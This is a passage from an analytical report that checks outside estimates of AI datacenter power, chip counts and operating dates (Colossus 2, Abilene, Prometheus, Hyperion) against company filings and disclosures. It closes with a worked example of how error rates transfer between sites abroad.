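The more precise counts came largely from the owners. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a note in which Epoch's analysts concluded that 110,000 GB200s were operating. They based this on an image of turbines that looked connected, little remaining construction, and earlier posts by Elon Musk. The image helped show that the site was ready to run, but the analysts couldn't have determined the number or model of the GPUs from it.

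The objection stands for chip type. The analysts infer the type from purchases and dates, but these sites barely test that inference because Epoch AI uses the owner's disclosure when there is one. Epoch's published accuracy figures cover cooling capacity and IT power but not chip type. A researcher could test the inference by predicting the chips without using the owners' disclosures, then comparing the predictions with those disclosures. Colossus would be a poor place to try this with Epoch's ownership data, since the record of xAI's chips in that data comes from the same data centers.

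### Power, known chips and unknown chips

An estimate of power capacity is more certain than a chip count based on it, and a chip count is more certain when the analyst knows the chip type. Suppose an analyst estimates that a building has 103 MW of IT power, as at Abilene, but the owner has disclosed nothing. The table applies Epoch's factor of 1.4 to that estimate, on the assumption that the building is full and contains only AI servers. If the chip type is unknown, the chips are assumed to be either all H100s or all of the GB200 generation.

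| Claim | Range | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 74–144 MW | 2.0 |
| Number of chips, known to be GB200 generation | 36,000–70,000 | 2.0 |
| Number of chips, type unknown | 36,000–105,000 | 3.0 |

If the analyst knows the chip type, converting power into a number of chips adds little uncertainty. Even a standard error of 10% in the power per chip would raise the uncertainty factor only from 1.4 to about 1.43, if the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale. If the chip type is unknown, the range for computing capacity also widens, from 91,000–178,000 H100e to 54,000–178,000 H100e.

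The uncertainty would be greater if the building could also contain TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips or, in China, Huawei's Ascend processors. If the power estimate were accurate to within a factor of 1.2 instead of 1.4, the range for unknown chips would still be 42,000 to 90,000. Knowing that the chips were GB200s would narrow the range slightly more, to between 36,000 and 70,000, even with the power estimate still at a factor of 1.4.

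## Colossus 2: estimates checked against a securities filing

Analysts who estimate the size of an AI cluster rarely find out whether they were right, but for Colossus 2 they partly did. Outsiders had been publishing estimates for eight months when SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, disclosed the number of chips and the power of each stage in the registration statement for its share sale. This is the closest the field has to a natural experiment, but SpaceX didn't date the stages, and analysts calculated some of the best-matching estimates from the filing itself.

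### The stages SpaceX disclosed

Epoch AI cites page 76 of the filing for these figures. The same passage appears in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated June 1. The table's last column is the power divided by the number of accelerators.

| Stage at Colossus 2 | Accelerators | "Compute power" | Status | Power per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | About 110,000 GB200 | About 210 MW | Online, built in 91 days | 1.91 kW |
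| Second cluster | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | Online, built in 64 days | 2.00 kW |
| Next phase | At least 220,000 GB300 | Over 400 MW | Expected | About 1.8 kW |

The three stages total 440,000 accelerators and 830 MW, but SpaceX described only half of those accelerators as online. The last row is a forecast, because SpaceX introduced the next phase with "We expect that once fully operational". It is also a minimum, because SpaceX qualified the figures with "at least" and "over".

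Without dates, matching a stage to a satellite image takes some guesswork. Epoch AI believes an image from October 19, 2025 shows the first cluster complete, but Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, a profile of the complex, says the building came online in January 2026. SpaceX's 91-day figure doesn't show which date is right, because the company doesn't specify when it started counting. Epoch's images show land clearing on February 28, 2025, 233 days before the October image, so the 91 days must leave out the early work if Epoch's date is right. Counting back 91 days from October 19 gives July 20. SemiAnalysis mentions a post by Elon Musk that showed racks installed in July, which fits Epoch's date.

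The comparison also depends on whether "compute power" means server power or IT power. Epoch assumes it means server power, and so derives 239 MW of IT power for the first cluster. Measured AI puts a rack of 72 such GPUs at roughly 130 kW, or 1.81 kW per GPU. SpaceX's figure of 1.91 kW per GPU is about 6% higher, so it may already include some equipment outside the racks. The first cluster's true IT power is probably between 210 and 239 MW.

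The same passage allows a small test at Colossus 1, where SpaceX reports a first cluster of about 100,000 H100s and 130 MW. Epoch AI lists 139 MW of IT power for that stage. If SpaceX means server power, the true IT power is 148 MW and the error ratio is 0.94. If it means IT power, the true figure is 130 MW and the ratio is 1.07. Epoch evidently didn't calculate its figure from the filing, which would have given 148 MW. But the number of H100s was already public, so the comparison tests only the assumed power per chip.

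### Estimates from before and after the filing

The filing became public on May 20, 2026, the day Willison (2026) quoted from it on his blog, so estimates published earlier could not have used it. The table compares five figures for Colossus 2 with the IT power that the filing implies under Epoch's interpretation of "compute power".

| Figure | Value | Published before May 20, 2026? | IT power based on the filing | Error ratio |
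|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chillers, August–September 2025 | 200 MW | Yes | 239 MW | 0.84 |
| Musk's claim, January 2026 | 1,000 MW | Yes | 239–490 MW | 2.0–4.2 |
| Cooling, January 2026 | 350 MW | Yes | 239–490 MW | 0.71–1.46 |
| Cooling, June 2026 | 850 MW | No | 946 MW | 0.90 |
| Turbines, June 2026 | 900 MW | No | 946 MW | 0.95 |

The evidence for the first row is strong. On September 16, 2025, SemiAnalysis reported 119 air-cooled chillers on the site as of August 22, with roughly 200 MW of cooling capacity. Climateer Investing (2025), a blog, reposted the passage with the same numbers six days later, which shows that SemiAnalysis didn't adjust them after the filing.

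Epoch AI counts 121 chillers in an image from September 8 and also arrives at 200 MW. The version of its page with this count is dated August 12, 2026, so the page alone doesn't prove that the analysts made the estimate before the filing. SemiAnalysis's nearly identical count makes it unlikely that Epoch worked backward from SpaceX's figures. The two extra chillers may have arrived between the two dates, or one team may have miscounted.

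The accuracy of the 200 MW estimate depends on what the figure refers to. If it is the heat the chillers can remove, and the cooling overhead is 1.1, the chillers can support only 182 MW of IT power, and the error ratio falls to 0.76. If SpaceX's 210 MW is already IT power, and the 200 MW estimate is too, the ratio rises to 0.95. In both cases, the estimate is too low but within the factor of 1.4 that Epoch claims for most of its IT power estimates.

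Some of the shortfall may come from timing. At about 1.65 MW per chiller, 239 MW would take 145 chillers, 24 more than Epoch counted. The company may have installed more chillers between early September and the day the first cluster was complete. Each chiller may also have been able to remove more heat than the analysts assumed. The filing doesn't give the cooling capacity, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

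SemiAnalysis also wrote that the cooling was enough for roughly 110,000 GPUs, the number SpaceX later disclosed. But this was not a blind estimate, because the planned chip count was already public. In July 2025, the Memphis reporter Hardiman described a post in which xAI said it planned to use 110,000 Nvidia chips there (*XAI's second data center to come online within weeks*). An analyst who knew only the 200 MW and used Abilene's 2.06 kW of IT power per GPU would have estimated 97,000 GPUs, which is 12% too low, or 88,000 after allowing for the cooling overhead, which is 20% too low. Both estimates also assume that the analyst knew the GPU model, which the company had announced, so this case doesn't test whether outsiders can identify an undisclosed chip.

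### Musk's gigawatt in January 2026

Musk had earlier confirmed that Colossus 2 could use a gigawatt of electricity or more, as Hardiman reported in *What Elon Musk said about xAI’s second Memphis data center*. By January 2026 he was presenting a gigawatt as achieved, when Epoch AI could see only about 350 MW of cooling, as Tom's Hardware reported.

An image from January 13 shows that an almost complete array of air-cooled condensers had been added next to the building since October, and two similar arrays appeared to be under construction. Epoch counted only the first cluster as running, with 239 MW of IT power.

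The second cluster may also have been running in January. SpaceX says it took 64 days and followed the first. If work began on October 19, the cluster would have been ready on December 22, and the site would have had 490 MW of IT power in January. But Epoch matches the second cluster to an image from April 6, when the first condenser array was operational. Because these dates differ, the table gives a range for January, and the filing can't be used to score the 350 MW estimate usefully. The estimate could be 46% too high if only the first cluster was running, or 29% too low if both were.

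Musk's figure of a gigawatt is about twice the site's IT power, even if both clusters were running. If he meant facility power, the turbines' limit of about 505 MW rules out a gigawatt. That limit also makes it unlikely that both clusters were running at full power, since 490 MW of IT power would have left almost nothing for cooling.

The claim also fails if neighboring buildings are counted. On December 30, 2025, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* reported that xAI had bought a building in Southaven, next to Colossus 2, and that Musk expected it to bring the company's total to almost 2 GW. Converge Digest's *xAI commits $20B to 2 GW AI data center in Mississippi* reported that the company aimed to begin operating that building in February, after Musk's announcement.

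SpaceX nevertheless repeated a version of the claim in its filing, where it calls itself the first company to deploy a "gigawatt-scale" training cluster. The glossary defines that term as infrastructure designed to generate, transmit or consume approximately one gigawatt or more. A site can meet this definition long before it has a gigawatt of working computers, so the claim can mislead readers who don't check the glossary.

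The images showed that the claim in the chief executive's post was too high by about a factor of two or more, months before the company published figures by stage. Detecting such a large exaggeration doesn't require an accurate cooling model, because even double Epoch's estimate of cooling capacity would have been only 700 MW. The images would have been much less useful for checking a claim of 400 MW.

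Epoch's own forecast of 1 GW of facility power by February 2026 was also too optimistic.

### Where the 946 MW came from

Epoch AI's figure of 946 MW for June 15 looks like the best result in the comparison, but it isn't an estimate from images. The analysts added SpaceX's three stages to get 830 MW of server power, then multiplied by 1.14:

(210 + 220 + 400) × 1.14 = 946 MW

Epoch's 490 MW for April comes from the first two stages in the same way. Its estimate of computing capacity also depends on the filing. The 1,112,000 H100e for June is SpaceX's 440,000 accelerators multiplied by about 2.53 H100e each. If SpaceX had overstated its chip count by a fifth, Epoch's figures would have had the same error.

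SpaceX had only forecast the third stage, so Epoch AI's analysts used the images to check whether the company had built it. They calculated that the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW, and concluded that SpaceX had finished the expansion in time.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from a blind estimate would be, because the analysts knew the expected answer before they did the calculations. That knowledge can unintentionally influence which of several plausible values they choose for a chiller's capacity or peak PUE. The check was still worth making, since a cooling estimate of 500 MW would have cast real doubt on the expansion, but it doesn't show what Epoch would have estimated without the filing.

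Strictly speaking, the two estimates also conflict with the 946 MW, since cooling and power supply are upper limits. The difference may be error in the cooling model. Measured AI reports that some of the coolers at Colossus 2 run dry for most of the year but evaporate water on the hottest days. A formula for dry fans would underestimate how much heat these coolers can remove in summer.

Rented or mobile equipment could also fill the gap. For February 2027, Epoch projects 1,531 MW of IT power but only about 1,390 MW of cooling, and assumes mobile coolers might supply the rest. The ratio of cooling to IT power in that forecast is 0.91, almost the same as in June.

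A third possibility is that SpaceX's "compute power" already means IT power. The site would then have had 830 MW of IT power in June, and the error ratios would be 1.02 for cooling and 1.08 for turbines. The 2025 chiller estimate would also be closer, with a ratio of 0.95. This interpretation fits the cooling evidence slightly better than Epoch's does, but the difference is too small to settle what SpaceX meant, given the errors Epoch reports at other sites.

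### SpaceX's total for the second quarter

SpaceX later published a figure that Epoch AI didn't use in its June estimate. According to Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026), published on August 4, the company ended the second quarter with 1.4 GW of nameplate capacity. This measure, which covers installed GPUs rather than generators, was 1.0 GW on March 31.

These totals cover the whole company, so the right comparison is with the sum of Epoch's estimates for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Epoch puts Colossus 1 at 340 MW of IT power in both periods. SpaceX's totals could measure either IT power or server power, so the table shows a ratio for each.

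| SpaceX's total | Epoch's IT power at both sites | Ratio if SpaceX means IT power | Ratio if SpaceX means server power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 GW, March 31, 2026 | 830 MW (April 6) | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 1.4 GW, June 30, 2026 | 1,286 MW (June 15) | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Epoch's figures are too low in every case. If its estimate for Colossus 1 is right and the company has few GPUs elsewhere, the whole difference is at Colossus 2, and the June estimate for that site would be 11% to 25% too low. Rounding explains some of this, because 1.4 GW could be as little as 1.35 GW, but not all of it. The company may also have installed more chips in the last two weeks of June.

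Epoch may have correctly estimated how much was running, even though its total differs from SpaceX's. SpaceX counts installed GPUs even if they are switched off, while Epoch tries to date when each stage begins operating. In March, part of the next phase may already have been installed without enough cooling to run. According to the filing, xAI was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2, so some of the chips were working, but this doesn't establish how many. Electricity or cooling-water records for each stage could narrow this down, but the filing doesn't include them.

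The increase between the two totals supports Epoch's view of the expansion. SpaceX added about 0.4 GW in the second quarter, and it had forecast just over 0.4 GW for the next phase. Epoch's estimates were already too low in March, so the shortfall probably comes from equipment missing from SpaceX's list of stages or from chips SpaceX had installed early.

### Three totals for the number of chips

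Published counts for "Colossus" differ by hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Part of the reason is that the sources group the buildings differently.

| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 440,000 | The three stages in the filing, all at Colossus 2 |
| 550,000 | The buildings in Memphis and Southaven that Measured AI calls Colossus 2 and Colossus 3 |
| 770,000 | Those buildings and Colossus 1 |

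Measured AI gets its total of 770,000 chips by adding 220,000 at Colossus 1, 350,000 in the Memphis building of Colossus 2 and 200,000 across the state line. The last two add up to 550,000, the same number xAI's lawyers gave for those two facilities in the lawsuit over the turbines. The totals differ only because Measured AI includes Colossus 1.

The state line does not explain the difference between 550,000 and 440,000. SpaceX's glossary defines COLOSSUS II as its data centers in both Memphis and Southaven. Epoch's 10 km rule also makes them one site, since they are a few hundred feet apart. Colossus 1 is outside that range, at just over 8 miles (13 km) away. Baxtel's *xAI* lists the Southaven building separately, along with a planned building called Minihard, so its entry for the main building does not cover the same site as Epoch's figure for Colossus 2.

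Some of the totals began as plans. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Is Ramping AI Compute At Breakneck Speed* reported that Musk announced in July 2025 that "the first batch of 550k GB200s & GB300s" was going live at Colossus 2. He may have meant that 550,000 chips were starting up, or only the first part of an eventual 550,000. SemiAnalysis found cooling for about 110,000 the following month, so if he meant the former, his figure was about five times too high. In October, SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI reportedly will spend $18B+ more on Nvidia chips* (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that xAI planned to buy another 300,000 GPUs for the site.

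The figure of 350,000 GPUs for the Memphis building may have a similar origin. Data Center Map's *xAI Colossus 2* gives it as the planned maximum, while Measured AI gives it as the number already there and puts the building's electrical power for computing at about 450 MW. That is 1.29 kW per GPU, well below the 1.9 to 2.0 kW in the filing. At the filing's rates, 450 MW would support 225,000 to 236,000 GPUs, close to the 220,000 in the first two clusters. Measured AI has probably combined a power figure from March with a GPU count that was planned or reached later.

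xAI may add more chips later. Basenor's *xAI Builds 'Minihard' Data Center in Tennessee, Adds 220K GB300 GPUs*, a post on a vendor's blog, describes a company presentation that assigns about 220,000 GB300s to Minihard. Minihard is probably the third building, whose roof Epoch found half complete in June, so its chips shouldn't count toward any total for that month.

SpaceX's power figures make 550,000 GPUs plausible for the end of June. The three stages average 1.89 kW per GPU, so 550,000 GPUs would need about 1,040 MW. Adding Colossus 1 brings the total to 1.34 to 1.38 GW, depending on whether the company means server power or IT power, which is close to its reported 1.4 GW. With 440,000 GPUs, the total would be only 1.13 to 1.17 GW. The extra 110,000 GPUs are consistent with SpaceX's "at least 220,000". Epoch assumes exactly 220,000 in that phase, so its count would be a fifth too low if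 the total were 550,000.

The cooling equipment supports fewer GPUs. The 850 MW that Epoch estimated in June is enough for about 395,000 if SpaceX's figures are server power, or 450,000 if they are IT power. SpaceX may have installed 550,000 GPUs before it could cool them all, or Epoch's model may have underestimated the cooling by roughly a fifth to a quarter. To tell which, we would need a dated count of the GPUs in each building and a record of how many were running, and SpaceX has published neither.

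## Abilene and Hyperion: dating and forecasting capacity

SpaceX's filing made it possible to check how well outsiders had judged the size of a cluster. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, by contrast, an analyst mainly has to work out how many buildings are running, because the site has eight similar ones and its developer, Crusoe, reported the power of one. No buildings are running yet at Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, so every figure for it is a forecast.

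### Four stages of a building

Companies quote capacity for planned buildings as well as for buildings full of working servers, so it helps to separate capacity into four stages.

| Stage | What exists | What an image shows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | Permits and contracts, perhaps cleared land | Bare ground | New Carlisle Buildings 19–32, June 2026 |
| Built | Walls and a roof | A finished roof, often with trucks around it | Abilene Building 4, September 2025 |
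| Equipped | Cooling and power equipment | Chillers, generators or a substation | Abilene Building 3, January 2026 |
| Operating | Servers that draw power | Often nothing new | Four tents at Meta's Prometheus site, August 2026 |

The last stage is the hardest to recognize because the servers are indoors. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI first assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which leaves time to install racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, the analysts wait until they see it before counting the building as operational.

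The rule can give dates that are months too early. Building 4 at Abilene had a complete roof on September 26, 2025, so the rule gives February 23, 2026, but Epoch now estimates May 23. For two buildings at Amazon's site in Indiana, Epoch first expected June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, a June image still showed unfinished generators and cooling equipment, and Epoch moved its estimate to October 19.

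Parked cars are another clue to a building's status. In September 2025, cars were parked in neat rows beside Building 1 at Abilene, while trucks and construction equipment surrounded Building 2. This is weak evidence by itself, because construction workers such as electricians also park at the site.

Spinning fans can leave specks of false color in a satellite image. Many satellite cameras record red, green and blue a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade is in a different place in each color. Cooling towers may also give off visible vapor, especially in cool weather. Neither sign is conclusive, because operators run cooling tests before the servers arrive, and dry chillers like those at Abilene give off no vapor even at full load.

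Heat is better evidence, as Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio shows. Prometheus combines weatherproof tents, rented buildings and conventional data centers. On August 31, 2026, a drone filmed six of the tents and their gas plant in infrared. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, the roof vents of four tents were bright and those of the other two were not. About 69% of the plant's turbine capacity appeared to be running, close to the 67% of tents with warm vents. The turbines may not have been at full power, so the match could be partly luck, but the bright vents are hard to explain unless something inside the tents was hot.

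Twelve more tents at Prometheus looked finished on the same day, but Epoch did not count them as operating because a drone had found no turbines running at their power plant on August 19. An ordinary photograph would not have shown whether the turbines were running.

Epoch AI seems to have been misled in this way earlier in the summer. In June, it estimated that Prometheus had about 760,000 H100e on May 28 and ranked it first in the world by computing capacity. It now estimates 419,000 H100e for that date. By that revised estimate, the June figure was 81% too high, mostly because it counted buildings that were not yet running.

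Thermal satellites might do the same job without a drone. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that thermal satellite images often show that a data center has started operating days or weeks before its owner announces it. SatVu sells these images, gives no error rates, and made the claim two months before the launch of its satellite HotSat-2.

Companies have confirmed a few dates, at least roughly. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says its Atlanta site started in October 2025, and Epoch's date is October 14. Epoch lists company disclosures among its evidence for the site, so it may not have estimated the date independently. Epoch's date for New Carlisle is probably late. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that seven buildings were running within seven months of September 2024, or by about April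 2025, whereas Epoch dates them to June 23. The same article calls the campus "fully operational" in October 2025, when Epoch counted only those seven of 30 planned buildings in use.

### Abilene, building by building

Epoch AI now gives the following timeline for Abilene.

| Date | Buildings operating | IT power | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | Finished exterior, and Crusoe's statement that the first phase was live |
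| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | Completion date in a Texas construction filing, and a January image |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | Finished exteriors in March, and a post by Oracle in April |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | Oracle's earnings call |
| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | The pace of construction at Building 3 |

Epoch settled on some of these dates only after Oracle had commented publicly. Judging how well Epoch's analysts did without that help requires looking at what they published beforehand.

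On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four buildings were operating, with 0.6 GW of facility power. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational in Abilene. Two buildings together have 206 MW of IT power, so Epoch had probably counted twice as many buildings as were running. Part of the threefold gap between 0.6 GW and 200 MW is the difference between facility power and IT power.

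Epoch illustrated its April report with an image from March 24, and it now interprets an image from that date differently. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two, which suggests that Oracle was still filling them. The difference was visible in March, but its significance is easier to judge after the owner's disclosure.

Epoch's building count, which had been two too high in April, was two too low in September, mostly because of a delay in updating. Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch's newest image was from July 27, when the last four buildings had roofs but work inside continued. Its database still showed four buildings and 421 MW until October 28, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. That capacity is 32% below Oracle's 618 MW.

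Oracle also disclosed how many GPUs it had delivered, which allows a closer check. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk as saying that Abilene received 131,000 GPUs in the quarter that ended on August 31, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter. The previous quarter's figure was therefore about 69,000, for a total of about 200,000 in six months. At 50,000 GPUs per building, that fills four buildings, which matches the increase from two to six.

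The deliveries suggest May 23 is still slightly early for Buildings 3 and 4. If both were empty at the start of March, the 69,000 GPUs delivered by the end of May would have filled only 1.4 buildings. At the summer's rate of about 1,400 GPUs a day, the second building would have been full around June 22. Oracle may have installed some of the GPUs before March, in which case Epoch's date could be right.

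### What the 618 MW can test

Epoch's current figure for September 10 is 618 MW, the same as Oracle's. The match doesn't show how well analysts can estimate a building's capacity from outside, because Epoch's figure of 103 MW per building came from Crusoe. Epoch used about 105 MW per building until October 28, when it lowered its projection for the full site from 843 to 824 MW.

Oracle's statement could test the number of finished buildings, but Epoch's current figure can't be scored on that either, because Epoch took the count from the call. The GPU deliveries support Crusoe's figure of 50,000 GPUs per building, but that figure is a developer's plan rather than a remote estimate.

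Oracle may not have measured power the same way throughout the call. Magouyrk said the company had delivered 850 MW with more than 300,000 GPUs across all its sites since the end of May, and Oracle's earnings release gives the same GPU count. Those figures work out to up to 2.8 kW per GPU, compared with 2.06 kW at Abilene. If the chips are similar, the company-wide figure appears to be facility power and the Abilene figure IT power. An analyst who treated the 850 MW as IT power and divided by 2.06 kW would get 413,000 GPUs, up to 38% too many.

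There is no disclosure yet for the last two buildings. Epoch noticed that Building 8 in March looked about the same as Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch estimated at the time that Building 3 had started operating seven months later, so it added seven months for Building 8 and got early November. Epoch has since moved its start date for Building 3 from April to May 23, which changes the result for Building 8 to November 18. Oracle's summer delivery rate gives a third estimate, since another 100,000 GPUs would have taken until about November 9.

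Epoch's database switched to 824 MW on November 1 because the forecast date had arrived, without a new image to confirm the figure. Oracle's next results should show how many buildings are finished. Its quarter ended on November 30, but by December 1 the company had not announced when it would report, according to finanzen.at's *Is Oracle Stock a Buy Before Its December Earnings Report?* (2026). If Oracle reports eight finished buildings, all three dates will remain possible.

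### Five forecasts of a gigawatt

On November 4, 2025, Epoch AI forecast the month in 2026 when each of five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. The forecasts were blind, but most of the sites have no ground truth, so the table compares the forecasts with Epoch's own later estimates. In the table, facility power is IT power multiplied by a peak PUE of 1.2 for New Carlisle, 1.43 for Abilene and 1.4 for the rest, and delays are counted from the middle of the forecast month.

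| Site | Forecast | Date Epoch's later estimates pass 1 GW | Facility power on that date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 23, 2026 | 1,092 MW | 67 days |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 15, 2026 | 1,324 MW | 120 days |
| Fayetteville | March 2026 | None projected | 890 MW at most | – |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | January 15, 2027 (projected) | 1,036 MW | 245 days |
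| Abilene | July 2026 | November 1, 2026 (estimated) | 1,178 MW | 109 days |

Assuming Abilene has passed 1 GW, the three sites that have done so were late by 99 days on average. Adding the projected date for Prometheus raises the average to 135 days. With the hyperscaler default of 1.2, Prometheus would not pass 1 GW until July 2027, and the average would be 180 days. These averages leave out Fayetteville, which makes the record look better than it is. If Prometheus and Fayetteville count as late only up to November 30, 2026, the average over all five sites is already 151 days.

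Outside records confirm two of the misses. Colossus 2 had no grid connection in April, and its turbines could deliver only 805 MW on April 6, so it can't have been running at a gigawatt then. Oracle's six buildings at Abilene needed about 880 MW in September, two months after the forecast date. The actual delays at those sites were therefore at least 50 and 57 days.

The error for Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site in Fayetteville, Georgia, was in size. Epoch had called the site borderline. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* now lists it at 636 MW of IT power and projects no further growth. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch doesn't know whether Microsoft will rent them.

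The expected schedule for Prometheus slipped gradually. In January 2026, GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) still reported a projection of more than 1,360 MW by late 2026. If that figure referred to facility power, Epoch now expects the site to reach it in July 2028 at the earliest.

All five forecasts were too early. If early and late errors were equally likely and the sites were independent, all five errors would fall on the same side one time in 16. But the sites aren't independent, since the same analysts forecast all of them with the same methods. The choice of sites also exaggerates the bias, because Epoch listed the ones it expected to pass 1 GW soonest, and such a list tends to include forecasts that are too early. Still, forecasts would be expected to run early when they rely on a rule that allows only 150 days after the roof and on construction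 schedules that developers write themselves.

The forecasts were more accurate about which sites would be the largest. A year later, the five sites with the most IT power in Epoch AI's data were the same five as in the forecasts. Epoch had also forecast 1.4 million H100e for Colossus 2 in 2026, and its estimate for late November was 1.475 million.

### Filings for Hyperion

SpaceX ran turbines at Southaven before the state had issued a permit for them. In Louisiana, Entergy Louisiana sought approval before building power plants for Meta, and the state's Public Service Commission approved a settlement on August 20, 2025. Muller (2025), in *Entergy Louisiana gains regulatory approval for massive Meta power project*, reports that the vote was 4–1. Epoch expects the first phase of the data center in January 2028, 28 months after the approval.

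The approved plan contains three gas plants of 754 MW each, or 2,262 MW in total, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). Entergy has since begun building two of them in Richland Parish, where the campus is. Louisiana Economic Development's *Entergy Louisiana breaks ground on new state-of-the-art generation facilities* lists their combined capacity as about 1,500 MW.

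A second, much larger request covers seven more plants. Meta and Entergy agreed on them in March 2026, and they would bring the total to ten plants and 7.5 GW, as Fortune reported. Meta had also added 1,400 acres to its original 2,250. In April the commission voted 4–1 to put the seven plants, with 5,200 MW, on a faster review schedule that skips a formal recommendation from an administrative law judge, according to Development Docket's *Louisiana Regulators Vote 4-1 to Fast-Track 5,200 MW of New Gas Plants* (2026). The vote did not approve the plants, so counting all ten would mix approved generation with a proposal.

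The approved 2,262 MW is generating capacity, not the data center's power. A utility needs reserve capacity for when a plant breaks down, and Entergy Louisiana presents the investments as an improvement for all its customers. The regional grid operator plans for a load of 1,800 MW at the site, about a fifth less than the generation. Epoch AI cites both figures and a credit-rating report that describes a 2,064 MW campus. It projects 1,632 MW of IT power, which would imply a peak PUE of 1.10 if the facility power is 1,800 MW, 1.26 if it is 2,064 MW, or 1.39 if it is 2,262 MW. All three are possible, so the filings don't show which facility power figure is right.

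### From gas plants to accelerators

Estimating the number of accelerators from power generation also requires guessing which chips Meta will buy for 2028. Two candidates are the B300, which Epoch believes Meta uses at Prometheus, and Nvidia's next-generation Rubin.

Epoch's figures for Meta's other recent sites imply that each B300 uses about 2.2 kW of IT power and provides 2.53 H100e. Its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, with both B300s and Rubins implies about 8.8 H100e per Rubin. For Hyperion, Epoch projects 4.14 million H100e from 1,632 MW, or 2.54 H100e per kilowatt, about twice the ratio at Abilene. If that projection assumes Rubins, each one needs about 3.5 kW.

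| Power assumed | IT power | Accelerators if all B300 | Accelerators if all Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,262 MW of generation, peak PUE 1.2 | 1,885 MW | 857,000 | 539,000 |
| 2,262 MW of generation, peak PUE 1.4 | 1,616 MW | 734,000 | 462,000 |
| 1,800 MW of load, peak PUE 1.4 | 1,286 MW | 584,000 | 367,000 |

The approved generation therefore corresponds to about 460,000 to 860,000 accelerators, though the lower end falls to 370,000 if the planned load is the better guide. In computing capacity, the range is from 1.5 million H100e (the fewest B300s) to 4.8 million (the most Rubins). The choice of chip affects the estimate more than the power figure does. Meta could also install its own chips or a mixture, which would widen the range further.

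Nobody can score this range yet because Hyperion has no working accelerators. Scoring it will require Meta to disclose the chips it installs there. An announcement that the first phase is open would test only the predicted date.

The date may turn out to be too late, an error in the opposite direction from the gigawatt forecasts. It comes from a Meta blog post and from the assumption that the campus will open when the three gas plants are finished. But the first two buildings already had roofs and much of their cooling in April 2026. Under the 150-day rule, they would have been running in September 2026 if they had had power. Epoch expected the grid connection for 1,800 MW to be ready on December 1, 2026, and believes the gas plants will serve as backup, so some buildings might open during 2027. Epoch's timeline has all 1,632 MW starting on one day, which is unlikely because, as Epoch itself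 has pointed out, campuses of this size come online in stages.

### Revisions to the Hyperion projection

Epoch's published projections for Hyperion have moved down and then up, but they don't all describe the same thing.

| Published | Projection | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 5 million H100e | The completed campus, with no completion date |
| June 2026 | 3.7 million H100e | January 2028 |
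| September 2026 | 4.14 million H100e, 1,632 MW of IT power | January 2028 |

The 5 million figure was for the whole campus and the 3.7 million figure was for a single date, so the drop may not be a correction. The June and September figures are directly comparable, and the September one is 12% higher. The increase could reflect more power or more efficient chips. If Epoch had already assumed 1,632 MW in June, a change from 2.27 to 2.54 H100e per kilowatt would explain all of it.

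The original projection of 5 million H100e could also prove far too low. Meta says the cluster will have 5 GW of capacity once complete, and the state describes this as IT capacity. Epoch sees no concrete evidence that the full 5 GW will be built at Holly Ridge alone, although the extra land and the seven proposed plants show that Meta is preparing to expand. At Epoch's current ratio, 5 GW of IT power would be 12.7 million H100e. Anyone scoring the projection in 2028 should compare the 4.14 million figure with the first phase alone.

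## When error rates measured in one country hold in another

Nearly all the true values used to check estimates of AI cluster size come from US sites. Applying the resulting error rates abroad is a transfer, which means using an error rate measured at one set of sites to judge estimates at another.

An error rate depends on both the method and the sites used to test it. Suppose a method comes within a factor of 1.4 of the true power at 80% of the tested sites. That 80% is an average over types of site, some easier to estimate than others. To be confident that it holds in another country, an analyst needs to know that each type of site is as common there as in the test set, and that the method is as accurate for each type. Either condition can fail on its own, and each failure needs a different remedy.

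### When the mix of sites differs

An analyst might test a method at 50 domestic sites and then want to use it in a country where most cooling equipment is indoors.

| Type of site | Domestic sites tested | Estimates within a factor of 1.4 | Share of sites abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment visible | 40 | 36 (90%) | 30% |
| Cooling equipment hidden | 10 | 4 (40%) | 70% |

The method succeeded at 40 of the 50 domestic sites, or 80%. If it works as well abroad for each type, the expected success rate there is much lower:

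0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 40% = 55%

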